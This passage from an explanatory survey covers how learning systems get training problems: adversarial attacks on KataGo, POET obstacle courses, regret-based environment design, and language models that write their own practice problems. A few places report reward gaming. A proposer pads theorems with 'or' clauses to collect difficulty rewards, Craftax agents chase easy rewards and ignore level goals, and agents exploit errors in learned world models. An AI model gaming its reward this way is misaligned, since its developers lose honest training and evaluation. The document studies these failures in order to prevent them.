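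These results form a rock-paper-scissors cycle at a very high level of play: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Other researchers had argued that such cycles fade as players of real games get stronger. An idealized form of self-play has been proven to converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real programs only approximate it. The rings of stones used in the attack are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it learned little about them from millions of games.

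KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions involving the attack. The original attacker soon won almost no games. After further training, it won 47 percent of games against the defended program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense further and tried two more. In one, an attacker and KataGo trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the vulnerability.

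| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks used some version of the ring. Against the December 2023 program, Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It won 91 percent of games at 512 positions per move, but worked less well against deeper search. Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, they suspect self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and habits does little to make a program explore.

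The defenses helped somewhat. One new attacker beat the nine-round program in 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move but in only 4 percent at 4,096, where further training no longer improved the attacker. More rounds might eventually close the gap, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation in the nine-round experiment as learning to resist them. KataGo could generate as many ordinary games as needed and learned quickly from any attack it was shown, but it was short of positions that exposed its undiscovered weaknesses.

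That shortage depends partly on computing power, because attackers are themselves trained programs. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to discover varied attacks with less compute, or training against populations of opponents, as AlphaStar did. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches directly for situations in which an agent fails, without first training an attacker. If such searches become efficient enough, computing power could produce the missing problems as well as the ordinary ones.

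### What the rules supply for free

AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules of each game it played. It used them to work out which positions could follow from a move, when a game was over and who had won. The rules of Go define about 10^172 positions and judge every finished game without error. AlphaZero's success therefore shows how much optimization can achieve once someone has provided a complete set of possible situations and a perfect verifier. It is much weaker evidence that, in fields without such a set and verifier, a system with enough computing power can generate all the problems it needs.

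Tesauro described this limit in 1995. A backgammon program can generate as much experience as its computer has time for, but a program learning to trade may have only a fixed record of past prices. It can't replay the market to find out what would have happened if it had bought a million shares.

People also chose the games, so AlphaZero didn't have to find out which ones were worth learning. A set of rules picked at random would probably be much shallower than chess or Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well, even though the same method works for both. So only the method of learning from supplied problems generalized.

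Mathematics and programming have good verifiers but no natural opponent that improves as the learner does. Self-play with language models in these fields therefore needs a substitute, usually a model that writes the problems.

### Societies that keep changing the game

One reply is that the games in these experiments were too simple, and that richer social interaction would keep creating new problems. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a shared fishery. Each person gains by catching more fish, but if everyone does, the fish run out. The group can solve this by punishing people who overfish. But punishing takes effort, so each member would rather leave it to the others, and the group now has to get people to share the policing. If it hires guards, someone has to watch the guards. Each solution creates another problem, often a larger and more complicated one. In simulations, learning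 agents have already taken the first step by punishing those who took too much.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that such interactions would generate enough variety, because societies can also get stuck in cycles. Other animals compete and cooperate too, yet they haven't accumulated inventions as people have. Leibo and colleagues propose that cultural memory explains the difference. People copy useful inventions and pass them on, so later generations can build on them instead of repeating old cycles. Larger populations are also less likely to lose a skill when one expert dies.

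Cultural memory does for a society roughly what a pool of past opponents does for a game-playing program, except that people can also combine old inventions into new ones. But cultural memory doesn't supply a verifier. A fishing community can see whether its fish are disappearing, but it has no rule for judging which of two ways of running the fishery is better. A simulated society would also need a world rich enough to support new inventions, or its agents might run out of strategies as the hide-and-seek players did. Leibo and colleagues leave open how to reproduce cumulative culture in software.

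## Generated environments: automatic curricula and POET

The hide-and-seek agents stopped at six strategies partly because people had fixed their boxes, ramps and physics in advance. A program that kept redesigning the world as the agents improved might avoid that limit. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tried this with POET, a program that creates obstacle courses in a two-dimensional simulation while training two-legged robots to walk through them.

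A short list of numbers describes each course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. A small neural network controls each robot. It receives 24 measurements, including ten distance readings, and drives four motors in the hips and knees. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

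POET starts with flat ground and one untrained robot, then repeats five steps:

1. It picks courses whose robots score at least 200 and randomly changes some of their numbers, which gives up to 512 candidate courses.
2. It tries the parent course's robot on each candidate and discards those where the robot scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
3. It ranks the remaining candidates by how much they differ from earlier courses and adds the most novel ones. Once there are 20 active courses, each new one displaces the oldest.
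4. It trains every robot a little on its own course by testing 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifting the original toward the better ones.
5. From time to time, it tries the robots on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the robot that was training there, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The second step does roughly what a pass-rate filter does for a stock of exercises, but POET can also make new courses when the old ones become too easy.

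### Stepping stones

Wang and colleagues tested whether the intermediate courses mattered by training new robots directly on courses that POET had made and solved, using the same learning algorithm. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 points on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on a rough hillside and 13.6 on a course with high stumps. The robots walked to the first serious obstacle and stood still until time ran out, because falling while trying to cross it would have lost them 100 points.

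A second comparison trained the robots on a hand-made curriculum. It began with flat ground and raised the obstacles in small steps toward the target course, moving on whenever the robot scored 200. This often worked for the easier targets but fell well short on the harder ones, even though the robots got as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its direct ancestors.

POET did better partly because robots could learn a skill on one course and use it on another. In one run, a robot on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up. POET then copied the upright robot back to the flat course. After 3,000 iterations there, it scored 349, while the crouching robot scored 309 with the same amount of training. Few people designing a curriculum for walking on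 flat ground would have thought to include stumps. When Wang and colleagues turned off the copying between courses in three more runs, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

These comparisons come close to the test for a bottleneck, because the learning algorithm and the number of training steps stayed about the same while the problems changed. But they favor POET in two ways. POET had already solved all the target courses, so the results don't show that it could solve a course chosen by someone else. The count of training steps also leaves out training on courses that didn't help solve the targets. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, so producing the stepping stones took a lot of computing power.

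Something similar can happen with language models. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) found that a model with 7 billion parameters failed to learn a past machine-learning competition when trained on it alone, but learned it when two other competitions were added. Their method, ExIt, creates further tasks by saving the model's own unfinished or imperfect solutions as new starting points, and it favors those from which the results vary most. The supply of new tasks therefore depends on the model producing varied solutions, and Jiang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to make a model's output less varied.

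### Counting new problems

POET's list of numbers allows only a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Random changes can add units and connections to this network, so in principle it can describe a landscape of any shape.

Enhanced POET also replaces POET's measure of novelty, which only compared the numbers that describe each course. The new method runs every robot, past and present, on a course and ranks them by score. A course counts as novel if it puts the robots in an unusual order. For example, a robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps.

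ANNECS measures progress by counting the novel environments that the system has created and solved. An environment counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every robot from the run so far, and if some robot eventually solves it. These conditions exclude impossible environments and variations on ones the robots have already mastered.

The count for the original POET rose at first and flattened after about 20,000 iterations. For the enhanced system, it rose almost in a straight line for all 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues think the first count flattened because the original system gradually ran out of new courses that its list of numbers could describe. They think the second slowed because, although the enhanced system could still find new courses, the courses had become so hard that robots needed more training before their courses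 could produce others.

The first curve is therefore fairly direct evidence that the supply of problems was running out, while the second shows optimization power starting to limit progress once that supply had grown. The count alone can't distinguish these cases, because it also stops rising if the system keeps making good problems but can't solve them. A shortage of problems is still a plausible explanation for the first curve, since robots with networks of the same size kept solving new courses in the enhanced system. But Wang and colleagues also changed the novelty measure and the rules for copying robots, so the richer landscapes may not account for all of the improvement.

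In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) tested whether the robots limit progress. When they ran Enhanced POET with 20 active courses instead of 40, the count rose more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. In the best version with controllers whose networks could grow, the count kept rising at a steady rate. They conclude that a network of fixed size eventually lacks the capacity for harder courses.

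That conclusion is shaky. It rests on only two runs of each system, and the best version used the most computation. That version's networks also generally ended up smaller than the fixed ones, which is hard to explain if the fixed networks lacked capacity. The extra computation, or a better way of searching for controllers, might explain the result just as well.

Wang and colleagues expect even the enhanced system to stop eventually, when there are no new landscapes that the robot could physically cross. They attribute this limit to the obstacle-course world and think the algorithm could continue in a richer one.

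### Choosing levels by regret

POET's thresholds of 50 and 300 points suit one robot and one scoring system. A more general method looks for levels, meaning particular settings of an environment, where the agent does much worse than it could. The size of that shortfall is called regret:

regret = best achievable reward − the agent's reward

The best achievable reward for a newly made level is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, one network designs mazes that two agents try to solve. The protagonist is the agent they want to train, and the antagonist is the second agent. The designer and the antagonist each receive the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist receives the negative of that difference.

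In the following example, with invented numbers, an agent earns more for reaching the goal quickly and nothing if it never arrives.

| Maze | Antagonist's reward | Protagonist's reward | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One wall in the way | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long maze | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded only for the protagonist's failures would get as much reward from the walled-in goal as from the long maze, but the protagonist would learn nothing from the walled-in goal. PAIRED's designer gets no reward for impossible mazes and the most for the single wall. Regret tends to be highest in the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet handle, because the antagonist finishes easier mazes faster. Once the protagonist learns to get around the wall, the regret there disappears and the designer has to find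 a harder maze.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. On the two hardest, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40 and 18 percent of trials. Agents trained against a designer that was trained only to make them fail did so in 10 and 0 percent, and agents trained with randomly placed blocks never reached it. Dennis and colleagues also prove that if all three networks reach an equilibrium, the protagonist's worst regret on any level is as low as possible. In practice, such training may not reach an equilibrium, and the designer is hard to train.

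*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) describes a simpler approach that doesn't train a designer. The program scores each level the agent has tried by how much the agent could still learn from it, and replays high-scoring levels more often. It also brings back levels the agent hasn't seen for a while, since their scores may be out of date. Later versions generate levels at random and estimate regret from how far the agent's results exceeded its own predictions.

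*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) points out that choosing from random levels becomes less effective as the agent improves, because fewer of them are at the right difficulty. Its method, ACCEL, makes small edits to levels that already have high regret, such as adding a block to a maze. On walking courses like POET's, ACCEL reached levels of comparable complexity with less than 0.05 percent of POET's simulated experience, using a single graphics processor. ACCEL trains one general agent and POET trains many specialists, so their results are not quite equivalent. Even so, a better search method greatly reduced the experience needed to find difficult levels in this kind of world.

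### Levels with little to teach

Practical estimates of regret can be badly wrong. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) collected 2,500 levels from a simulated robot-navigation task, with success rates spread evenly from zero to one. They compared two common estimates with p(1 − p), which is highest when the success rate p is one half. One estimate did not correlate with p(1 − p) and the other correlated only weakly, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. In a version with several robots, the leading regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels.

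Their fix is to try the current agent on 5,000 random levels, keep the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), and train on a mixture of those and new random levels. This did better than the regret-based methods in all four domains they tested. True regret also worked well in settings simple enough to compute it, so the weakness of the regret-based methods was in their estimates of regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) likewise finds that existing estimates miss the most difficult levels as environments grow, and proposes a better estimate.

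Trying out thousands of levels is practical in a fast simulator but much less so with language models. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from a language model's internal activity, how often a solver will succeed at a new task. A task generator that used these predictions needed 22,592 solver attempts, all made in advance. One that tested its tasks on the solver during training needed 53,664 and produced less useful tasks.

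Even when regret is calculated exactly, the levels with the highest regret may be ones the agent can't learn from. Suppose a goal is behind one of two identical doors. Someone who knew the level would always open the correct door, but the agent has to guess, so practice can't remove its regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that a designer seeking the highest regret can end up choosing only levels like this. The agent then stops improving, even though it could still learn from levels with lower regret. With the paper's modified method, the agent keeps learning in such cases.

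A level can also be learnable but irrelevant to the developers' goals. *All Life is Problem Creation* addresses this by rewarding a generator for how much the solver improves on a chosen target task. The generator receives data on the solver's behavior from a few diagnostic mazes, then makes mazes suited to the solver's current weaknesses. Solvers learned faster this way than by training directly on the target mazes, even though the generated mazes looked different. In POET, too, training directly on a task wasn't always the best way to learn it. This method still depends on someone deciding what is worth learning, because it needs a target task.

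### Worlds written as code

All the generators described so far work within a space that people designed, such as maze grids or ground heights. A generator that writes programs has a much larger space, since a program can specify any world that a computer can simulate. But most of those worlds would be useless. Even if the generator produced only learnable tasks, they could be endless versions of kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions.

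*OMNI* (2023) uses language models to select interesting tasks from those an agent can learn, on the theory that the models learn what people find interesting from human writing. Agents did better with tasks selected this way than with tasks chosen at random or only by how fast the agents were learning. However, the tasks came from a limited set.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the tasks too. One model reads a sample of earlier successes and failures and describes a new task in words. Another turns the description into code for the simulated world, the rewards and a test for success. A third compares the task with similar earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't interesting enough. A simulated robot then trains on the task, and if it fails, the system can make the task easier or change the rewards.

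In five short runs, the system adapted its tasks to what the robots had learned. After a robot failed on terrain with many obstacles, for example, the system wrote a similar course with fewer. In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at six. The automatic success tests were less reliable, matching people's judgments only 72.7 percent of the time in a study with 50 participants.

Faldor and colleagues added a third condition to the ANNECS count: a language model must rate the new task as interesting compared with those already solved. The count kept rising for as long as they had the resources to run the system. They call this a new high point for the field, but their runs covered far fewer tasks than Enhanced POET's and may have been too short to show a slowdown. In a longer run that produced 200 tasks, they didn't train any robots on the tasks and assumed that all of them could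 be solved. The new condition also relies on a language model's ratings of tasks that language models had chosen.

The system could write code for only one physics simulator, which Faldor and colleagues acknowledge as its main limit. They suggest letting it modify simulators or write new ones. That would greatly extend the range of possible tasks, but make it harder to find good tasks and to check that they work as described.

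More recent systems use generated code to train agents for a particular goal. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) prepares an agent for Craftax, a game of gathering resources, making tools and fighting. A program picks a practice level that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variations it mostly fails. A language model then writes another variation, which can change the map, the starting equipment and the rules of combat. A fifth of the agent's experience always comes from the real game, and the agent's results there go back to the language model.

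At first the agents tended to ignore the goals of the practice levels and collect the game's easy rewards, such as those for eating. This also misled the language model, because an ignored level looked the same as one that was too hard. Mitsides and colleagues solved this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's expected return in the real game.

The agent scored 17 percent higher on average than agents trained with the best earlier method. It also won some late-game fights, which agents trained with earlier methods never did. More capable language models wrote better sequences of levels, so progress in AI can improve the supply of training problems. But the language model was only writing sequences for a game that people had made, so the results don't show that it could keep supplying problems once the agent had mastered Craftax.

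*Envs-FORGE* (2026) follows a similar pattern. It instructs a language model to make easy environments harder, turn hard ones into intermediate "bridge tasks", and vary those already at a suitable difficulty. The model must also preserve the skills the original environment exercised, so that it can't make a task easier just by replacing it with an unrelated one.

An alternative to writing code is to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what happens after each action, so that an agent can practice inside its predictions. Genie, a model from 2024, generates playable game worlds this way. Faldor and colleagues note that such work concentrated on making worlds and didn't train agents in them or adjust the difficulty. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains agents in generated worlds and uses level replay to choose what they practice.

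Nobody has to program the rules of a learned world, but its predictions can be wrong, and an agent might learn to exploit the mistakes. Mitsides and colleagues therefore kept the original game engine, so that the physics and rules of their levels would stay consistent. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, also list environment errors among the main risks of generated training. They stress that a generated environment has to behave like the setting it represents, and that its tasks have to stay varied, solvable and relevant.

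### How long open-endedness has lasted

Several of these projects aim for open-endedness, which Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define in terms of an observer's predictions. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as obstacle courses, designs or trained agents. The observer studies the artifacts produced up to time t and predicts a later one, produced at time T. The expected error of that prediction is L(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

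- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

The first condition means that no matter how much of the series an observer has studied, some later item will be harder to predict. The second means that studying more of the series always improves the predictions. Suppose an observer who has studied 100 obstacle courses predicts the 200th with an error of 5 and the 300th with an error of 8. The 300th is more novel. If studying 50 more courses reduces the error on the 200th to 3, the series is also learnable.

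A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because the observer eventually learns how the static behaves and then sees nothing new. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to an alien with superhuman knowledge.

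No finite experiment can show that a system meets this definition, because the novelty condition has no end date. Hughes and colleagues therefore also call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible variations. AdA kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training, and then the gains began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this both to limits in the range of tasks and to the size of the agent's neural network, but they don't show which mattered more. The figure of 25 billion can greatly overstate how much there is to learn, because the variations share the same few themes.

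In 2024, Hughes and colleagues also considered AlphaGo open-ended, though only within Go, because it kept finding strategies that could beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. They argued that large models trained on fixed datasets were not yet open-ended but could become part of a system that was.

Enhanced POET and OMNI-EPIC were both still producing new tasks when their runs ended. Neither result establishes open-endedness in Hughes and colleagues' sense, because ANNECS counts tasks that are new and solvable for the system's own agents. An outside observer might have stopped learning from the tasks much earlier. Enhanced POET's full run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Biological evolution has continued for billions of years, but it had a whole planet as its environment and, as Faldor and colleagues point out, used an immense amount of computation.

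## Language models that write their own problems

In OMNI-EPIC, language models wrote tasks for a simulated robot. A language model can also write tasks for itself, usually in programming or mathematics, where software can check the answers. The model has two roles: the proposer writes problems and the solver attempts them. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty, so the proposer has to write harder problems as the solver improves. Nobody has to supply problems, so in principle the loop could run as long as developers pay for computing power, but in many experiments the solver stopped improving much sooner.

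### Tasks checked by running code

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such a loop around short Python programs, with one model both writing and solving the tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden from the solver. Suppose the program returns the second-largest number in a list. The solver might see the program and the list 4, 9, 7 and have to predict the output, 7. It might see the program and the output 7 and have to find a list that produces it. Or it might see several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and have to write a program that also works on examples it hasn't seen.

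For the first two kinds of task, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the output. The system keeps the task if the program runs without errors, gives the same output twice and avoids packages that could damage the computer. For the third kind, the proposer adds new inputs and a description to an earlier program. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, each prompt to the proposer included a few of its own earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

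The solver then attempts each new task several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts gives the proposer a reward of 0.875, while one it gets right four times gives 0.5. The proposer therefore gets the most reward from tasks the solver nearly always fails, although a mix of successes and failures is most likely at a pass rate of one half.

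One 7-billion-parameter coding model raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4 this way. The best comparable model in the paper, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. The coding model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though all its practice tasks were about code. Gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tests similar to the practice tasks, the smallest model leveled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

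Zhao and colleagues also tried training only the solver, with no rewards for the proposer. The average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell further, to 43.8, when they kept the rewards but stopped showing the proposer earlier tasks for two of the three kinds of task. Variety seems to have mattered more here than training the proposer to hit a particular difficulty. However, the two roles share parameters, so training the solver also changed the tasks the unrewarded proposer wrote.

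### Answers decided by majority vote

Python can't check most questions written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used the solver's own majority vote instead. Their proposer writes a mathematics question, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer earns

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

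minus a penalty for writing many similar questions in one batch. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, and ten out of ten earn nothing. In each round, the trained proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver practices on those where between three and seven answers agreed.

The average mathematics scores rose quickly and then fell:

| Model size | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
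|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The larger models peaked later, but all three got most of their improvement in the first round. An 8-billion-parameter model did too, gaining 4.2 points in the first round and 1.3 in the next two combined, according to the *R-Zero* project page.

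Majority voting is probably part of the trouble. VentureBeat reported that 79 percent of the majority answers were correct in the first round, and that the share fell as the questions got harder. The method selects questions on which the solver is unsure, and its majority answer is least reliable on those questions. When the majority is wrong, training makes the solver give that wrong answer more often.

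The questions also get worse. *R-Diverse* describes a "Diversity Illusion", in which questions look varied but keep exercising the same few patterns. R-Zero penalizes similar questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to old patterns in later rounds. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, found that the questions grew longer without necessarily targeting what the solver got wrong. In one of their examples, the proposer only added story text around the same problem.

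The decline doesn't always come this early. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter model that learned from questions about images the system had generated. Its visual mathematics score rose from 50.7 to 54.1 percent in three rounds and to 56.6 percent in five. But five rounds are too few to show whether such a loop can keep improving a model.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a self-play loop for more than 200 rounds. They argue that a proposer rewarded only for difficulty eventually collapses into repeatedly writing a type of problem that has the right pass rate but teaches nothing useful. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, a guide that judges the proposer's problems.

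The researchers measured progress on 3,323 target problems, which are theorems for the proof checker Lean ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. They first removed theorems that existing provers could prove easily. Software had translated the theorems from ordinary language, which sometimes makes a true statement false, so they also removed any that one model could disprove or another judged unprovable.

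The solver, proposer and guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that has already had extensive training in Lean. Each round goes as follows:

1. The solver makes eight attempts to prove every target theorem.
2. For each target that the solver has never proved, the proposer reads the statement and writes a simpler theorem that might help with it. The solver makes eight attempts at that one too.
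3. Lean checks the proofs, and the guide scores the new theorems.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, except those of theorems it proved in more than half its attempts. The proposer trains on its reward, and the guide stays as it was.

The proposer's reward is a product:

reward = difficulty score × guide's score

The difficulty score is 1 − s, where s is again the share of successful attempts. It is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 percent in that round. The guide rates how useful the new theorem would be for proving the target (0 to 5), how complicated its conclusion is (0 to 4), and whether it has assumptions that aren't needed (0 or 1). Then

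guide's score = usefulness + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero, and the score is automatically zero if the complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for usefulness, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, which the system then rescales against the others in the batch. A harder theorem that the solver proves only once earns nothing if its conclusion is a tangle of unrelated clauses.

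To compare methods over the long run, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once:

share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of texts the models have generated, a stand-in for computing power. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the limit the curve approaches as C grows. At C = C_mid, the share is halfway between R₀ and A, and B determines how steep the curve is. A is an extrapolation, since no run is long enough to reach it.

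Self-Guided Self-Play's fitted limit was 67.1 percent of the targets. Bailey and colleagues describe this as 7 percent higher than the limit of the best plain RL method, which trained on the targets alone. Self-Guided Self-Play passed that limit in fewer than 80 rounds. Plain RL failed to prove 1,346 of the theorems in about 4 million generations. Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10 percent of those in about 8 million generations, making steady progress from the start.

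After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had also proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did in four attempts at each. This doesn't mean the smaller model is the better prover, because it had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem while training on them, and its count includes every theorem it proved at least once.

### Changing one part at a time

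Bailey and colleagues then changed parts of the method, and these tests bear directly on whether problems or optimization power run short.

In one version, the proposer didn't see the targets. It was told to write an interesting Lean theorem that was neither trivial nor too hard, and its reward depended only on difficulty. It wrote plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but they were unrelated to the targets, and the solver proved no more targets than with plain RL.

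Another version showed the proposer the targets but removed the guide. The solver had far more solvable problems to train on, but it proved fewer targets throughout the run, and the fitted limit was 65.5 percent. After about 4 million generations, the proposer had begun to write theorems whose conclusions joined many claims with "or". Over 80 percent of its theorems eventually had "or" in the conclusion, compared with less than 10 percent of the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a statement is true if any one of its claims is true, so this may be an easy way to write something long and confusing that the solver can still sometimes prove.

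With the guide, the proposer kept writing theorems about as long as the targets. For one target about the sides of a triangle, it wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, one of the cases a proof would have to cover.

The difference between 67.1 and 65.5 percent is small. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the limit varied by about 1.1 percent, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. All the refits used a single training run, so the limit might vary more if the whole experiment were repeated. The change in the theorems is much clearer than the change in the limit. Even without the guide, the method did substantially better than plain RL, so most of the benefit came from showing the proposer what the solver was trying to prove.

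A simpler way to prevent collapse is to leave the proposer untrained. This version beat plain RL but did worse than the other two versions that saw the targets. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems the frozen proposer could write and had fewer left to learn from, until the method was hardly different from plain RL. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also uses a frozen proposer. A Gemini model writes variants of the problem AlphaProof is working on, and AlphaProof trains on them before trying again. A frozen proposer may be good enough for a single problem, since it only has to stay useful until AlphaProof finds that proof.

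The last test switched the solver's training to CISPO, a method related to GRPO. The solver's attempts at a given theorem became nearly identical, so almost all of them succeeded or almost all failed. The proposer earns no reward in either case, so it had no signal to learn from. The fitted limit was essentially the same as with CISPO and no proposer.

So the number of learnable problems was not the bottleneck in this experiment. Relevant problems raised the limit even though the model and the solver's training method stayed the same. But the supply of relevant problems also depended on optimization. It shrank when the proposer stopped learning, and it ran out when the solver's training algorithm removed the variety from its attempts. Doubling either the computing power for the CISPO version or the number of unrelated theorems would probably have achieved little.

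People also supplied some of the relevance. The targets came from human mathematics, and the researchers wrote the guide's instructions after reading theorems from a long trial run and identifying their flaws. The instructions told the guide to give such theorems lower scores. The researchers expect a fixed guide to become inadequate for the hardest targets, because what counts as a helpful stepping stone changes as the solver improves. Even the best version's fitted limit leaves about a third of the targets unproved. The experiment doesn't show how many of those need better stepping stones, how many need a larger model, and how many are false statements that got through the filters.

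### Rewarding the proposer for progress

A pass rate shows whether a model can learn to solve a problem, but not whether learning to solve it is worthwhile. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) separates these questions by comparing two sets of programming problems with the same mix of difficulties. One set consisted of chains, each containing easy, medium and hard variants of a problem, while the problems in the other set were unrelated. Models trained on the chains became better at medium and hard questions than models trained on the unrelated problems.

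The most direct way to find out whether a problem helps is to train on it and see. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, do this in a system called SOAR, for mathematics problems that the starting model failed in all 128 attempts. A teacher model writes practice problems, a student trains on them, and the teacher's reward is

reward = student's accuracy on hard problems after practice − accuracy before

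This reward can't go up just because a problem has the right pass rate, but calculating it takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reimplementation in which each step required 16 short training runs to compare four groups of 64 problems. All 64 problems in a group got the same reward, so the teacher had no signal about which of them had helped.

CompassPlay estimates a problem's usefulness without the extra training runs. For any problem with a known solution, one can calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the model's error on that solution would change if each of its parameters changed slightly. CompassPlay calculates one gradient g for the new problem and another, g_ref, for a set of reference problems that represent the goal. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

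reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The dot in the numerator means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results, and the bars give each gradient's length. Suppose a model has only two parameters and g_ref is (4, 3). The proposer earns 24/25 = 0.96 for a problem with gradient (3, 4), because learning it would move the model in nearly the same direction as learning the reference problems. It earns only 7/25 = 0.28 for a problem with gradient (4, −3), even if the solver succeeds at both problems equally often. Dividing by the lengths prevents the proposer from earning more just by finding problems with large gradients.

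*CompassPlay* first tests this in Absolute Zero's setting, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. The proposer never saw them and kept writing coding tasks. After the same number of steps, average accuracy was 1.5 points higher in coding and 2.7 points higher in mathematics than with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. The mathematics result is uncertain because scores varied by 2.9 points between three runs of the new method. Each step of the new method also takes about a third longer. When both methods used 69 GPU-hours, the new method's lead was 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 points in mathematics.

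A control run trained only the solver and gave the proposer no reward. It scored 48.0 in mathematics and 55.0 in coding, compared with averages of 47.7 and 56.9 for Absolute Zero's reward. This result and the small effect that Zhao and colleagues found suggest that training a proposer for difficulty alone adds little in this setting, at least over 200 steps.

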